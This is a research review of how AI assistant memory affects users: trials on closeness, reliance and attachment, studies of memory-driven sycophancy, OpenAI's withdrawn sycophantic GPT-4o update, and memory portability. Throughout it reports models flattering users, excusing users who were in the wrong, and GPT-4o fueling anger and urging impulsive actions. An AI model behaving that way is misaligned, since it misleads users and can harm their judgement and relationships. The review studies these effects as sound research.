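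Evidence on whether disclosure then leads to closeness is mixed. The two rose together in the DeepMind trial, but its design can't show whether one caused the other. Two other trials assigned personal topics at random. In one, Kirk and colleagues had half of their participants discuss their emotions and personal lives with an AI and the other half discuss UK politics. The personal group's reliance on the AI was 8.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the gap grew over the month. But the researchers measured reliance by asking people whether they wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice. Discussing UK politics gives people little advice to act on, so some of the gap probably came from how reliance was measured.

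In a trial by MIT and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), people talked to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants given personal topics ended up slightly less emotionally dependent than those who could discuss whatever they liked (0.06 points lower on a five-point scale), but also slightly lonelier. Both differences faded among people who used ChatGPT more each day. People who typed disclosed more than people who used voice, and were also slightly more dependent once the researchers accounted for time spent. These differences are small and point in different directions, so they don't establish that telling a chatbot more makes people attached to it.

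### Do people feel closer to it?

Akbulut and colleagues measured closeness with a standard test. People saw seven pairs of circles, one circle for the user and one for the chatbot, with increasing overlap, and picked the pair that best fitted the relationship. On a scale from 1 (least overlap) to 7 (most), the average was 4.16 in the comparison group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile.

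Repeated use made a larger difference. Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session in all three groups, or about 0.6 points from the first day to the last. The researchers report this as *d* = 0.19 per session, but they divided by the variation left over after accounting for differences between people. The usual definition divides by the full variation between people, which would give a smaller number.

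The trial can't rule out a modest effect of memory. Judging by its margin of error, the true difference between the memory and comparison groups could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.23 to +0.28 points. The upper end would be nearly half the effect of five days of use. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of about *d* = 0.3, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, participants rated the AI each week on a 100-point scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend", and memory moved the average 3 points toward "friend". Memory also raised ratings of how conscious AI assistants seem by 4.5 points. Its other effects were mostly null, including those on emotional health and on social health, which covered loneliness and contact with other people.

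The summaries may have contributed to these changes because they recorded what the AI had said about itself. An AI that says on Monday that it loves jazz can say so again on Thursday, which makes it easier to think of it as one continuing character. The trial didn't test this explanation, and summaries of only facts about the user might have had less effect.

The AI's manner mattered much more than memory. The researchers adjusted the model's warmth by adding a learned list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal calculations:

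a′ = a + λv

Here a is the model's internal state at one layer, v is the steering vector, and λ is the steering strength. The researchers trained v on pairs of answers so that adding it makes the model friendlier and more personal, and subtracting it makes the model cold and formal. Participants talked to a model with λ set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones moved people 14.5 points toward "friend", nearly five times the effect of memory, and raised their sense of being understood by 10.3 points.

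Among participants whose chatbot had no access to earlier chats, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points more personalized than those with a cold one. A chatbot's warmth can therefore make people feel remembered even when it has stored nothing about them.

Ibrahim and colleagues found something similar in a three-week trial in early 2026. Participants felt slightly more understood by a version of GPT-4o as the weeks went on, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. This feeling grew faster when the model consistently affirmed their views, but it also grew when the model stayed neutral. Of the measures taken at each session, only feeling understood rose over time.

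These results may explain why memory added so little. A fluent, attentive answer to what someone has just typed already gives them much of the feeling of being known. Both memory trials also tested a fairly mild form of memory. The DeepMind model had instructions to be discreet, and neither trial's assistant contacted people between sessions to ask, for example, how a job interview had gone. An assistant that did so might have a stronger effect.

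### Do people rely on it more?

On the first day of the DeepMind trial, people were less willing to follow advice from a chatbot that remembered them, the opposite of what was expected. On a seven-point scale of willingness to act on the advice, the memory group scored 0.34 points lower than the comparison group, and the survey group scored 0.39 points lower.

Memory can't explain this result in the memory group, because it was the first conversation and there was nothing to remember. The researchers say in a footnote that the difference may come from the instructions, because the memory version got the same advice on personalizing its answers as the survey version, while the comparison version didn't. So the memory version was told to make nearly every answer specific to the user, but it had no information about the user.

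The personalized and comparison models may also have had different instructions about emotion. The researchers write that, after a pilot, they told the model in all groups not to intensify users' emotions, but the prompts they print include that instruction only in the personalized versions. If the comparison model lacked it, its advice may have been more emotional and so perhaps more persuasive.

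The paper's main text offers another explanation, that people resist a model which seems to know them before they have built any rapport. This could apply to the survey group, but it can't explain the nearly identical drop in the memory group, whose model had no information about its users yet.

Willingness to follow advice rose in every group over the five days. The survey group partly caught up with the comparison group, but the memory group didn't reliably do so. On the last day, the memory group's estimated average was still about a quarter of a point below the comparison group's. If memory makes people follow advice more readily, five days wasn't long enough to show it.

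The researchers also tested behavior by asking participants, after the final session, to list up to 20 physically possible uses for a paperclip. Participants could click for AI suggestions, some of which were impossible. The researchers promised 10 cents for each valid use and a $2 bonus if every use was valid, although everyone eventually got the full amount. Accepting impossible suggestions would be a sign of overreliance, and neither personalized group accepted more of them than the comparison group.

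The memory group accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions per person. That may reflect greater reliance, but accepting good suggestions is usually sensible. A paperclip test is also weak evidence about the kind of reliance people worry about, because someone can reject a silly use for a paperclip and still let a chatbot decide whether they should leave a marriage.

Memory seems to have made people slightly less approving of seeking advice and emotional care from chatbots in general. After the five days, all groups were more accepting of people seeking advice, care and friendship from AI, but the memory group agreed less than the comparison group that it is acceptable to seek advice (*d* = −0.23) or emotional care (*d* = −0.16). These tests were also exploratory, and the first-day difference in instructions could have contributed.

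### Does it replace other people?

Akbulut and colleagues asked participants before and after the study how comfortable they would be asking an acquaintance, a friend, an expert such as a therapist, or a chatbot for personal advice. Afterwards, the comparison group was most comfortable with the chatbot. Adjusting for initial comfort, they rated friends 0.62 points lower than the chatbot on a seven-point scale, experts 0.66 lower and acquaintances 1.26 lower. The researchers report that comfort with human advisers fell in the comparison and memory groups but not in the survey group. The gap between experts and the chatbot was 0.30 points smaller in the survey group than in the comparison group. The gap for friends was 0.25 points smaller, but that difference wasn't quite statistically reliable.

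Their explanation is that an assistant that recalls yesterday's conversation resembles a person, and so competes with friends, while one that draws on a large survey profile is obviously a machine. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison group, whose chatbot remembered nothing. People's comfort with human advisers fell in that group too, and memory made the decline neither worse nor better.

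It's also unclear whether the chatbot caused the decline. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and people's feelings about asking friends may have shifted during a week of thinking about difficult relationships. The question about chatbots also changed. Before the study, it was about chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini, but afterwards it was about the one people had just used for five days, so they may have been rating how familiar it was.

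Stronger evidence that chatbots can affect human relationships comes from the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which involved no memory. They assigned 1,364 US adults to a chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations in three weeks about personal dilemmas. Compared with the neutral group, people with the affirming chatbot were:

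- nearly as inclined to take a problem to the AI as to friends and family, with a gap 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.19)
- less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7 (*d* = 0.20)
- no less likely to spend time with other people.

In the researchers' analysis, the result on satisfaction was linked less to feeling understood by the AI than to how closely the AI matched the people in participants' lives. In a separate study of 592 people, those who had just talked to the affirming chatbot expected it to take more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem (*d* = 0.18).

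The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user might be in the wrong, such as by refusing to help someone, so agreement would have had more effect than in ordinary chats. They suggest that memory could intensify these effects, or cause similar ones without any flattery, but they didn't test this.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

People can also become attached to something they enjoy less and less. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm models lost most of their early lead in how engaging people found them. But participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 2 points per week out of 100 across all groups, and slightly faster with warm models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Their feeling of being understood fell over the same period.

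At the end, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence because their sadness at stopping grew while their enjoyment declined. They estimated that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 who had emotional talks with a warm model instead of political talks with a cold one. These categories aren't diagnoses, and they depend on whether a person's ratings rose or fell over four weeks, so a small drift could put someone in the dependent group.

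Attachment was strongest at a moderate level of warmth (λ = 0.5), and the warmest model put people off. The researchers also had a model score the friendliness of 100 AI systems released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 system was equivalent to λ = 0.28, fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment. How warm companies make their assistants probably matters more for attachment than whether they turn memory on, at least over a month.

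Over that month, warm models didn't measurably improve or harm people's emotional or social health. People who had emotional conversations ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations). This difference seems to come from the political group, which improved slightly compared with a separate group who talked to the AI only once, while the emotional group stayed about the same. People weren't randomly assigned to the two studies, so the comparison with that group is less certain.

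### Time spent

Memory might also increase reliance by making people return more often. Neither trial could show this, because both fixed the number of sessions. Participants in the DeepMind trial couldn't go back for a second conversation the same night, and they had to finish to get paid. If Daniel's assistant becomes more useful as it learns about him, the first sign of dependence may be that he opens it ten times a day instead of two.

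The MIT and OpenAI trial can't isolate the effect of memory because, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), both the text and voice versions had memory and custom instructions enabled. Participants could use ChatGPT for longer than the required five minutes a day, and daily use averaged 5.3 minutes, ranging from 1 minute to nearly 28.

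Fang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for their starting levels. Each standard deviation of extra daily use was associated with 0.10 points more dependence on a scale of 1 to 5, where the average after the first week was only 1.45, and 0.03 points more loneliness on a scale of 1 to 4.

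The researchers didn't assign how long people talked, so the findings about usage time are correlations. A breakup, for example, might have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed it and met its requirements, and those who stopped chatting daily probably differ from those who continued.

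A better trial would randomly assign people to an ordinary assistant with memory on or off, let them use it as much as they liked for several months, and then turn the memory off for those who had it. Researchers could then compare how often each group returned and whom they asked for help, and ask those who lost the memory how they felt about it.

### What paid trials leave out

In the DeepMind trial, memory had no large, immediate effect on most people over five days of paid conversations. But by the last day, the memory version could draw on only about an hour of earlier conversation, and a heavy ChatGPT user may build up more than that in a weekend. The slightly faster growth in disclosure might continue for months or stop after two weeks. Several early effects of warmth shrank over time in the four-week trial, which is a reason not to assume that the growth would continue.

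Small trials are also poor at detecting rare harms. Suppose memory led one user in 1,000 to become seriously dependent. With about 330 people in the memory group, there would be about a 28% chance (1 − 0.999³³⁰) of including even one such person, and researchers couldn't tell from one case that memory was responsible. Among 100 million users, the same rate would affect 100,000 people.

People at higher risk may also be less likely to join these studies, since someone in a crisis is unlikely to sign up for daily sessions with attention checks. Kirk and colleagues write that their results describe the general population, and that reports of users in mental health crises suggest serious harm is possible for vulnerable people. Ibrahim and colleagues, however, found that the main effects of the affirming chatbot were no stronger among people with weaker social ties, so researchers can't assume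 that loneliness alone identifies who is at risk.

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI are another gap in the research. Their makers design them to form emotional bonds with users, and Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with them as with ChatGPT. Earlier research on Replika found that some dependent users believed the chatbot had needs and feelings that they had to look after. A companion that remembers last month's quarrel could strengthen that belief. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, and those who had were more likely to become dependent on ChatGPT. Their habits may have carried over, or they may already have been more prone to dependence.

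Some families have sued over deaths that they link to chatbots, in one prominent case partly blaming memory. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it designed GPT-4o to make users psychologically dependent. They blame several features, including its human-like manner, its tendency to affirm what users say, and its persistent memory, which they say stored intimate details about their son. OpenAI denied responsibility in its response that November. Because the parents blame these features together, even a ruling in their favor might not establish how much memory contributed.

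## Does an assistant that knows your views repeat them back to you?

Suppose Ines tells her assistant in March that homework does children little good, and it saves this as one of her opinions. In October she asks it what research on homework has found. If the answer leans towards her opinion, she may become more confident in it. Next time she may say that homework is a waste of time, and if the assistant saves that too, its later answers may reinforce the stronger opinion.

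Four things have to happen for Ines to end up there:

- The assistant saves her opinion but loses whatever counted against it.
- The saved opinion pulls later answers towards it.
- Those answers make her surer, or keep other views from her.
- The assistant saves the surer opinion, and the next round starts from there.

Researchers have mostly tested how a user's known views affect an assistant's answers, partly because these tests don't need human participants. In PersistBench, the median model failed about 97% of the sycophancy questions, but the benchmark was built by searching for questions that cause failures. Tests with more ordinary questions have found lower and more varied failure rates.

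### Do models agree more when they know the user?

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between 38 students at US colleges and a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini. The students brought their everyday questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all ten cases. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

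The models answered with no information about the user, with a student's full conversations, or with a short memory profile that software had extracted from them. The changes below are estimates in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no user information | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
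| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No reliable change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a profile of the user raised the share of answers that excused the user from about 30% to about 75%. Oddly, the short profile had more effect than the conversations it came from. The researchers suspect this is because the profile came with a prompt telling the model to personalize its answer.

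Other results also suggest that an accurate picture of the user doesn't fully explain the models' agreeableness. The two models checked for this were no more agreeable towards students whose personalities they had described accurately. Unrelated conversations containing nothing about any user raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A second test was closer to Ines's question about homework. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained possible US government policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to a student's conversations. Students rated how well the answers matched their own political views on a four-point scale. On average, the conversations made no reliable difference, but the answers did match students' views more closely when the model could infer their politics. Going from no guess at a student's politics to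 a very accurate one was associated with a rise of about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

The students' conversations were mostly about coursework, health, travel and similar subjects, yet Claude guessed their politics reasonably accurately for 45% of students and GPT-4.1 Mini did so for 71%. An assistant might therefore mirror an opinion that its user has never stated. This is an early result, based on only 38 students and two models. The researchers also couldn't test the memory features of ChatGPT or other products, which developers can't access through the companies' programming interfaces.

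Some mirroring is intentional, and users who ask for a slant at least know it is there. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that ChatGPT should take a middle position by default but become "super woke" or conservative if the user asks.

### Adviser or debating partner

Knowing who a user is can have the opposite effect when the user wants advice. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, descriptions of invented users. The descriptions included details such as age, education and personality, but not opinions. Another model then compared each answer with one written without the description, so a score of 50% means the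 description made no difference.

The personalized answers were more emotionally supportive in about 65% of comparisons and more hedged in about 70%. But when users asked for personal advice, the personalized answers were more accepting of the user's account of the problem in only 27% of comparisons, so the models usually challenged the user more when they had a description of the user. On Reddit conflicts like those in the student study, the description did not consistently change whether the model blamed the user. In debates, after the model had argued for a position and the user had agreed or disagreed, the personalized reply was more open to the user's opinion 70% of the time.

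Kelley and Riedl suggest that a model advising someone uses personal details to diagnose the problem, while a model in a debate uses them to find common ground. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. They also ran ten-round debates between two copies of Qwen3 235B. Giving the defending copy a description of its opponent didn't make it change sides more often. It changed sides more often when the opponent also argued from invented personal experience, but that result depends on what the user says as well as what the assistant has stored.

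The student study found large increases in sycophancy on Reddit conflicts, while Kelley and Riedl, who gave the models no instructions about using the description, found no shift in blame. This fits the suspicion that the instruction to personalize caused much of the increase, but the studies also used different models and measures, so the comparison can't confirm it. If the suspicion is right, a company could reduce the problem by rewording its prompt.

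### What memory software leaves out

An assistant can save a user's opinion without the conversation around it. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this at the AI company Writer. They generated short conversations in which an invented user expresses a mistaken belief, then asked a model a related question. In one example, the user thinks a healthy knee bends no further than 115 degrees. The software saves the belief, and the model later chooses 115 as the normal limit instead of the correct 135.

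The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly without any context and counted how often it switched to the user's mistaken option once it had context. They compared giving the model the full earlier chat with giving it memories from three commercial systems, including Mem0 and Zep. Unlike Mem0, Zep also keeps the original messages.

| Model | Science and medicine: full chat | Science and medicine: Mem0 | Moral questions: full chat | Moral questions: Mem0 | Moral questions: Zep |
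|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9% | 7.8% | 6.1% | 41.0% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.1% | 10.2% | 1.6% | 40.2% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 7.1% | 17.9% | 6.4% | 55.3% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6.5% | 11.5% | 16.2% | 69.8% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 46.7% | 17.3% |

The paper's headline figure, a 25-fold increase, is for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on moral questions. The increases on science and medicine were much smaller, and MiniMax 2.5 did slightly better with the third system, MemOS, than with the full chat. The moral questions are also more debatable, because the user had stated a principle that could justify the action most people would reject. Some users would want an assistant to apply their principles, but someone asking for an independent opinion would not.

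Mem0 and MemOS build memories mainly from the user's messages, so they tend to lose the assistant's objections. When the assistant had criticized the user's principle in the earlier conversation instead of supporting it, GPT-5.2's sycophancy on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. With Mem0, it fell to 6.9% when the user also admitted the mistake. The software could record a user's change of mind but mostly missed the assistant's disagreement. In Ines's case, it might keep her opinion of homework and drop the studies the assistant had cited against that opinion.

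Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0 with GPT-5.2:

| Change | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Sycophancy, moral questions | Correct answers on a recall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warn the model that memories may be opinions or mistakes | 5.8% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extract memories from the assistant's messages too | 5.6% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Replace the memories with a summary of the conversation | 4.7% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

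The researchers reject the warning because it reduced recall, but a one-point loss seems acceptable given such a large drop in sycophancy. The summary worked best. Summaries of different lengths did about equally well, so what the software leaves out seems to matter more than how much it leaves out. The summary covers both sides of a conversation, whereas the profile in the student study described only the user, which may help explain why the summary reduced sycophancy and the profile raised it. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, which a real product would need.

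Removing stored beliefs altogether would also prevent some useful corrections. On science and medicine questions where the user was right and the model had been wrong, memories led GPT-5.2 to the correct answer about 40% of the time.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has acknowledged this problem in its own product. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model had been validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and efforts to make better use of memory and fresher data. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main training reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

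OpenAI said that user memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. This is weak reassurance, because the company also admitted that its pre-release checks didn't measure sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

People tend to like being agreed with. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people discussed a controversial topic with GPT-5, which took a randomly assigned side. Participants rated it as more trustworthy, competent and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Matching their personality had little or no benefit. A company that trains on ratings therefore has to counteract a reward for mirroring users' opinions, whether or not its assistant has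 memory.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. GPT-5.1, released later that year, was the only model in the student study that didn't become more agreeable when given information about the user. Even without that information, though, it excused the user 41% of the time.

### Do people become surer?

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how agreement could mislead even a careful reasoner. Such a person updates a belief with Bayes' rule:

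p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Here h is a hypothesis, d is new evidence, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The rule gives more weight to hypotheses that make the evidence likely. It leads towards the truth if d is a fair sample of the world. But a sycophantic assistant chooses examples that fit the user's current hypothesis, h\*, so d comes from p(d | h\*) instead.

Suppose Ines is 50% sure that homework does little good. The assistant shows her four findings, each twice as likely to turn up if she is right. Her odds double each time, from 1:1 to 16:1, which makes her 94% sure. But if the assistant picked the findings to match her opinion, she would have seen them even if she was wrong, so she should still be 50% sure. Batista and Griffiths show that a population of users like Ines gets no closer to the truth on average, while each person becomes surer of what they first believed. United Nations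 University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a similar model by Kartik Chandra of MIT and colleagues, in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into delusion.

These proofs are about imaginary people, so Batista and Griffiths also ran an experiment. They asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another example.

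| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked (default behavior) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Most people were wrong, so their confidence should have fallen. The default chatbot raised it only slightly (*d* = 0.24), but the bigger problem was that it gave people little reason to doubt themselves. The experiment was a five-minute game with nothing at stake, and it didn't involve memory, because the chatbot learned each guess during the same conversation.

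Experiments on real opinions found similar effects. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* describes trials by Rathje and colleagues in which people discussed political issues such as gun control with chatbots told to validate or question their views. According to Batista and Griffiths, the agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* covers a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, in which more than 2,400 people read or received advice on personal conflicts. Sycophantic advice made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Both teams used chatbots designed to be sycophantic, and an assistant with one saved opinion would probably be less consistently sycophantic.

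In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had people debate controversial topics with GPT-4o, which they had told to argue the opposite side. For one group, the model also had the person's background and opinions. On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed by an average of 0.93 points with the personalized model and 0.87 with the ordinary one, compared with 0.75 for people who only read an opposing statement. The model's own position changed more, by 1.48 points when personalized and 1.19 when not, and mostly towards the user. The difference between the personalized and ordinary models' changes could be due to chance. These averages count movement in either direction, so they don't show whether people became surer of their original opinions.

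Personal information can also make people more open to changing their minds. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), the AI gave everyone the same recommendation and evidence, but using the person's context raised the share who reconsidered their decision from 35.0% to 59.2%, without detectably changing their ratings of the AI. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports that people who got personalized replies from a bot moved closer to the facts than a control group, though that difference seems to reflect having a bot at all, not just personalization. Personal details seem to make an assistant more influential, and whether they harden a user's opinion depends on what the assistant says.

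### Does the surer opinion go back into memory?

None of these experiments traced a person's opinion into memory, then into an answer, and then back into memory. The last step is an assumption, though a reasonable one, because ChatGPT has saved most of its memories without being asked, and Mem0 recorded it when users took back a belief.

But a memory system can store an opinion without its strength. If the entry reads "thinks homework does little good" in both March and October, later answers may lean towards Ines's view without leaning further each time. That steady bias would still be a problem. Memory systems also miss many updates, so a stronger version of her opinion might never replace the weaker one.

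The most alarming cases may not need persistent memory, because in a long conversation the model can read its own earlier praise in the context window. Jain and colleagues cite a New York Times report about a man who became convinced, over 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. One man's story can't show how much the chatbot contributed to his belief.

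### Is this the filter bubble again?

People had a similar worry about social media. Eli Pariser's "filter bubble" thesis was that personalized feeds narrow what people see. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) says that it "has held up well empirically", citing research in which recommendations became less diverse over time. But one of the studies it cites, by Bakshy and colleagues, found that Facebook users' own choices also reduced the political diversity of what they saw. These findings are about what people saw, and don't establish that narrower feeds made anyone's beliefs more extreme, which was the larger fear.

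Short experiments have shown that agreeable chatbot answers can change people's beliefs, but researchers know little about whether memory narrows what people see. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that, as of April 2026, no study had directly tested how personalization affects the news and news sources a chatbot presents. Its article describes Jain and colleagues' results as if they covered news updates, but the study used explanations of policies.

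There is some evidence that chatbots narrow what people see even without memory. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which searching through a chatbot led people to see a more selective range of information, even when the model was designed to be neutral. The user's wording is one likely cause. Batista and Griffiths give the example of people who search for "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", get results to match, and don't notice that their query was slanted. Ines could get a one-sided answer just by asking why homework doesn't work.

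In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), AI agents choosing for people made less diverse and less distinctive choices than people made themselves. This made people's choices more alike, which is almost the opposite of a private bubble. A chatbot may also affect politics differently from a feed. *DeliberationBench* (2026) found that 4,088 conversations with language models shifted people's beliefs on many topics. Organized public discussions had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but there was no sign that these conversations did.

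A chatbot's slant could be harder to notice than a feed's. A feed selects posts that other people wrote, so a user can see who wrote each one and may come across an opponent's. A chatbot writes a new answer to fit the question, usually in a neutral tone. In interviews described by CJR, all 20 participants preferred using AI to going directly to news publishers, partly because they thought it was less biased.

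Ines could check for a slant by asking her question about homework again in a temporary chat that can't read her memories. Answers vary, so she would need to ask a few times. An assistant could run the same comparison itself and tell her when her saved opinion had changed the answer.

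## Does accumulated memory make it hard to switch assistants?

If Ines gets tired of checking her assistant for slanted answers, she may want to move to a competitor. Opening a new account takes a minute, but the new assistant has no record of Tomás's allergy, her diet or how she likes her lesson plans laid out. She has to supply all of it again or accept worse answers for a while. The switching cost is what a user loses in time, quality or data by moving to another assistant.

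The economist Paul Klemperer described three kinds of switching cost in the 1980s. Transaction costs are the effort of the move itself, such as closing one bank account and opening another. Learning costs come from getting used to a new product, and contractual costs come from the seller's terms, such as loyalty points that a customer loses by leaving. A customer will stay with a worse product as long as the rival's advantage is smaller than the cost of moving. Sellers therefore have a reason to charge new customers less and raise the price once they have settled in.

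Lower switching costs can bring prices down. From 1993, American businesses could keep their toll-free numbers when they changed phone companies. The economist Brian Viard later found that AT&T and MCI cut their prices in response.

Memory is an unusual learning cost because the product gathers information about the customer, whereas most learning costs come from the customer learning to use the product. A toll-free number can be moved whole, but a memory can grow with every conversation. Much of it is also text that the company's software wrote. A user can retype an allergy, but she can't retype a conclusion about her that she has never seen. This part of memory is probably growing, now that ChatGPT relies on a background process instead of a list of saved memories. Preferences trained into a model's parameters would be even harder to move. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues fitted "soft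 tokens" to each person, which are numbers that work only with the model they were trained on.

Switching can be easier than this suggests. Ines can move gradually by using two assistants at once, though each then learns only part of her life. She is also better off without some of what she loses, such as the old note about the kitchen or the saved opinion on homework.

### An illustrative example

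Suppose memory saves Ines one minute in each of five chats a day, and a rival needs eight weeks to learn as much about her. These numbers are invented. On the first day with the rival she loses five minutes. If it catches up steadily, she loses an average of 2.5 minutes a day for 56 days, or 140 minutes in total. In general:

switching cost = ½ × m × D × (1 − k)

Here m is the minutes memory saves per day, D is the days the rival assistant needs to catch up, and k is the share of the memory she can bring with her. If an import tool transfers 70% of the memory, the time she loses by switching falls to 0.3 × 140 = 42 minutes.

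That figure holds if the rival still needs the full eight weeks to learn the missing 30%. If it learned at the same speed as before, it would close the gap in about 17 days and she would lose only about 13 minutes. Slower learning is probably more realistic, because the details an import misses may be the ones that rarely come up.

Two hours is a small price for a better assistant, but the cost comes at the start and the benefit comes later. Suppose the rival is also a better product and saves her 20 seconds more per chat, or 1 minute 40 seconds a day:

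| | No import | Import carries 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Time lost on the first day because of missing memory | 5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Total time lost because of missing memory | 140 minutes | 42 minutes |
| First day on which the rival saves her more time than the old assistant | Day 38 | Day 1 |
| When she has made up all the lost time | After 12 weeks | She is never behind |

Without an import, a user who tries the rival for a week would conclude that it is worse, even though it would serve her better in the long run. An import tool may therefore matter more because it helps people give a rival a fair trial than because it saves them an hour and a half.

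The example uses a high estimate of the time memory saves. Saving one minute in each of five chats a day adds up to about 30 hours a year, far more than the 50 minutes Ines would save by not repeating her food restrictions. The trials that switched memory on and off also found no detectable difference in how useful people considered the assistant. But the time lost by switching grows quickly for heavy users, because doubling both the daily saving and the catch-up time quadruples it.

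### What people can move today

The oldest method is an export file. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, a user can request a ZIP file of chat history and other account data, which can take up to seven days to arrive. If the user requests it through ChatGPT's settings, the download link expires after 24 hours. The chats come in JSON, which software reads easily, along with a viewer for people. Users can't export their own data from Business, Enterprise or Healthcare workspaces. OpenAI warns users to export before merging a personal workspace into one of these, because they may not be able to afterwards.

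An export file gives someone a copy of their chats but not a working memory. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* explains that people can't transfer memories, custom instructions or GPTs (customized versions of ChatGPT) even between two ChatGPT accounts. They can upload the old conversations to a new chat, but ChatGPT can refer to the file only in that chat.

In early March 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool for bringing memories from other assistants into Claude, and Kanchwala (2026), in *How To Shift Your Data From ChatGPT To Claude AI*, described how it works. Google announced a similar tool for Gemini on March 26. Android Authority pointed out that Google's tool doesn't connect to the other service. Anthropic's doesn't either, and both rely on the user to copy and paste:

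1. The new assistant supplies a prompt asking for everything the old one has stored about the user.
2. The user pastes the prompt into the old assistant, which writes a list.
3. The user pastes the list into the new assistant, which saves the facts it extracts.

Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* includes a prompt with instructions for the old assistant to keep the user's own words where possible, give dates, and leave nothing out. But the result is still a model's answer and may be as incomplete as the one Joshi got.

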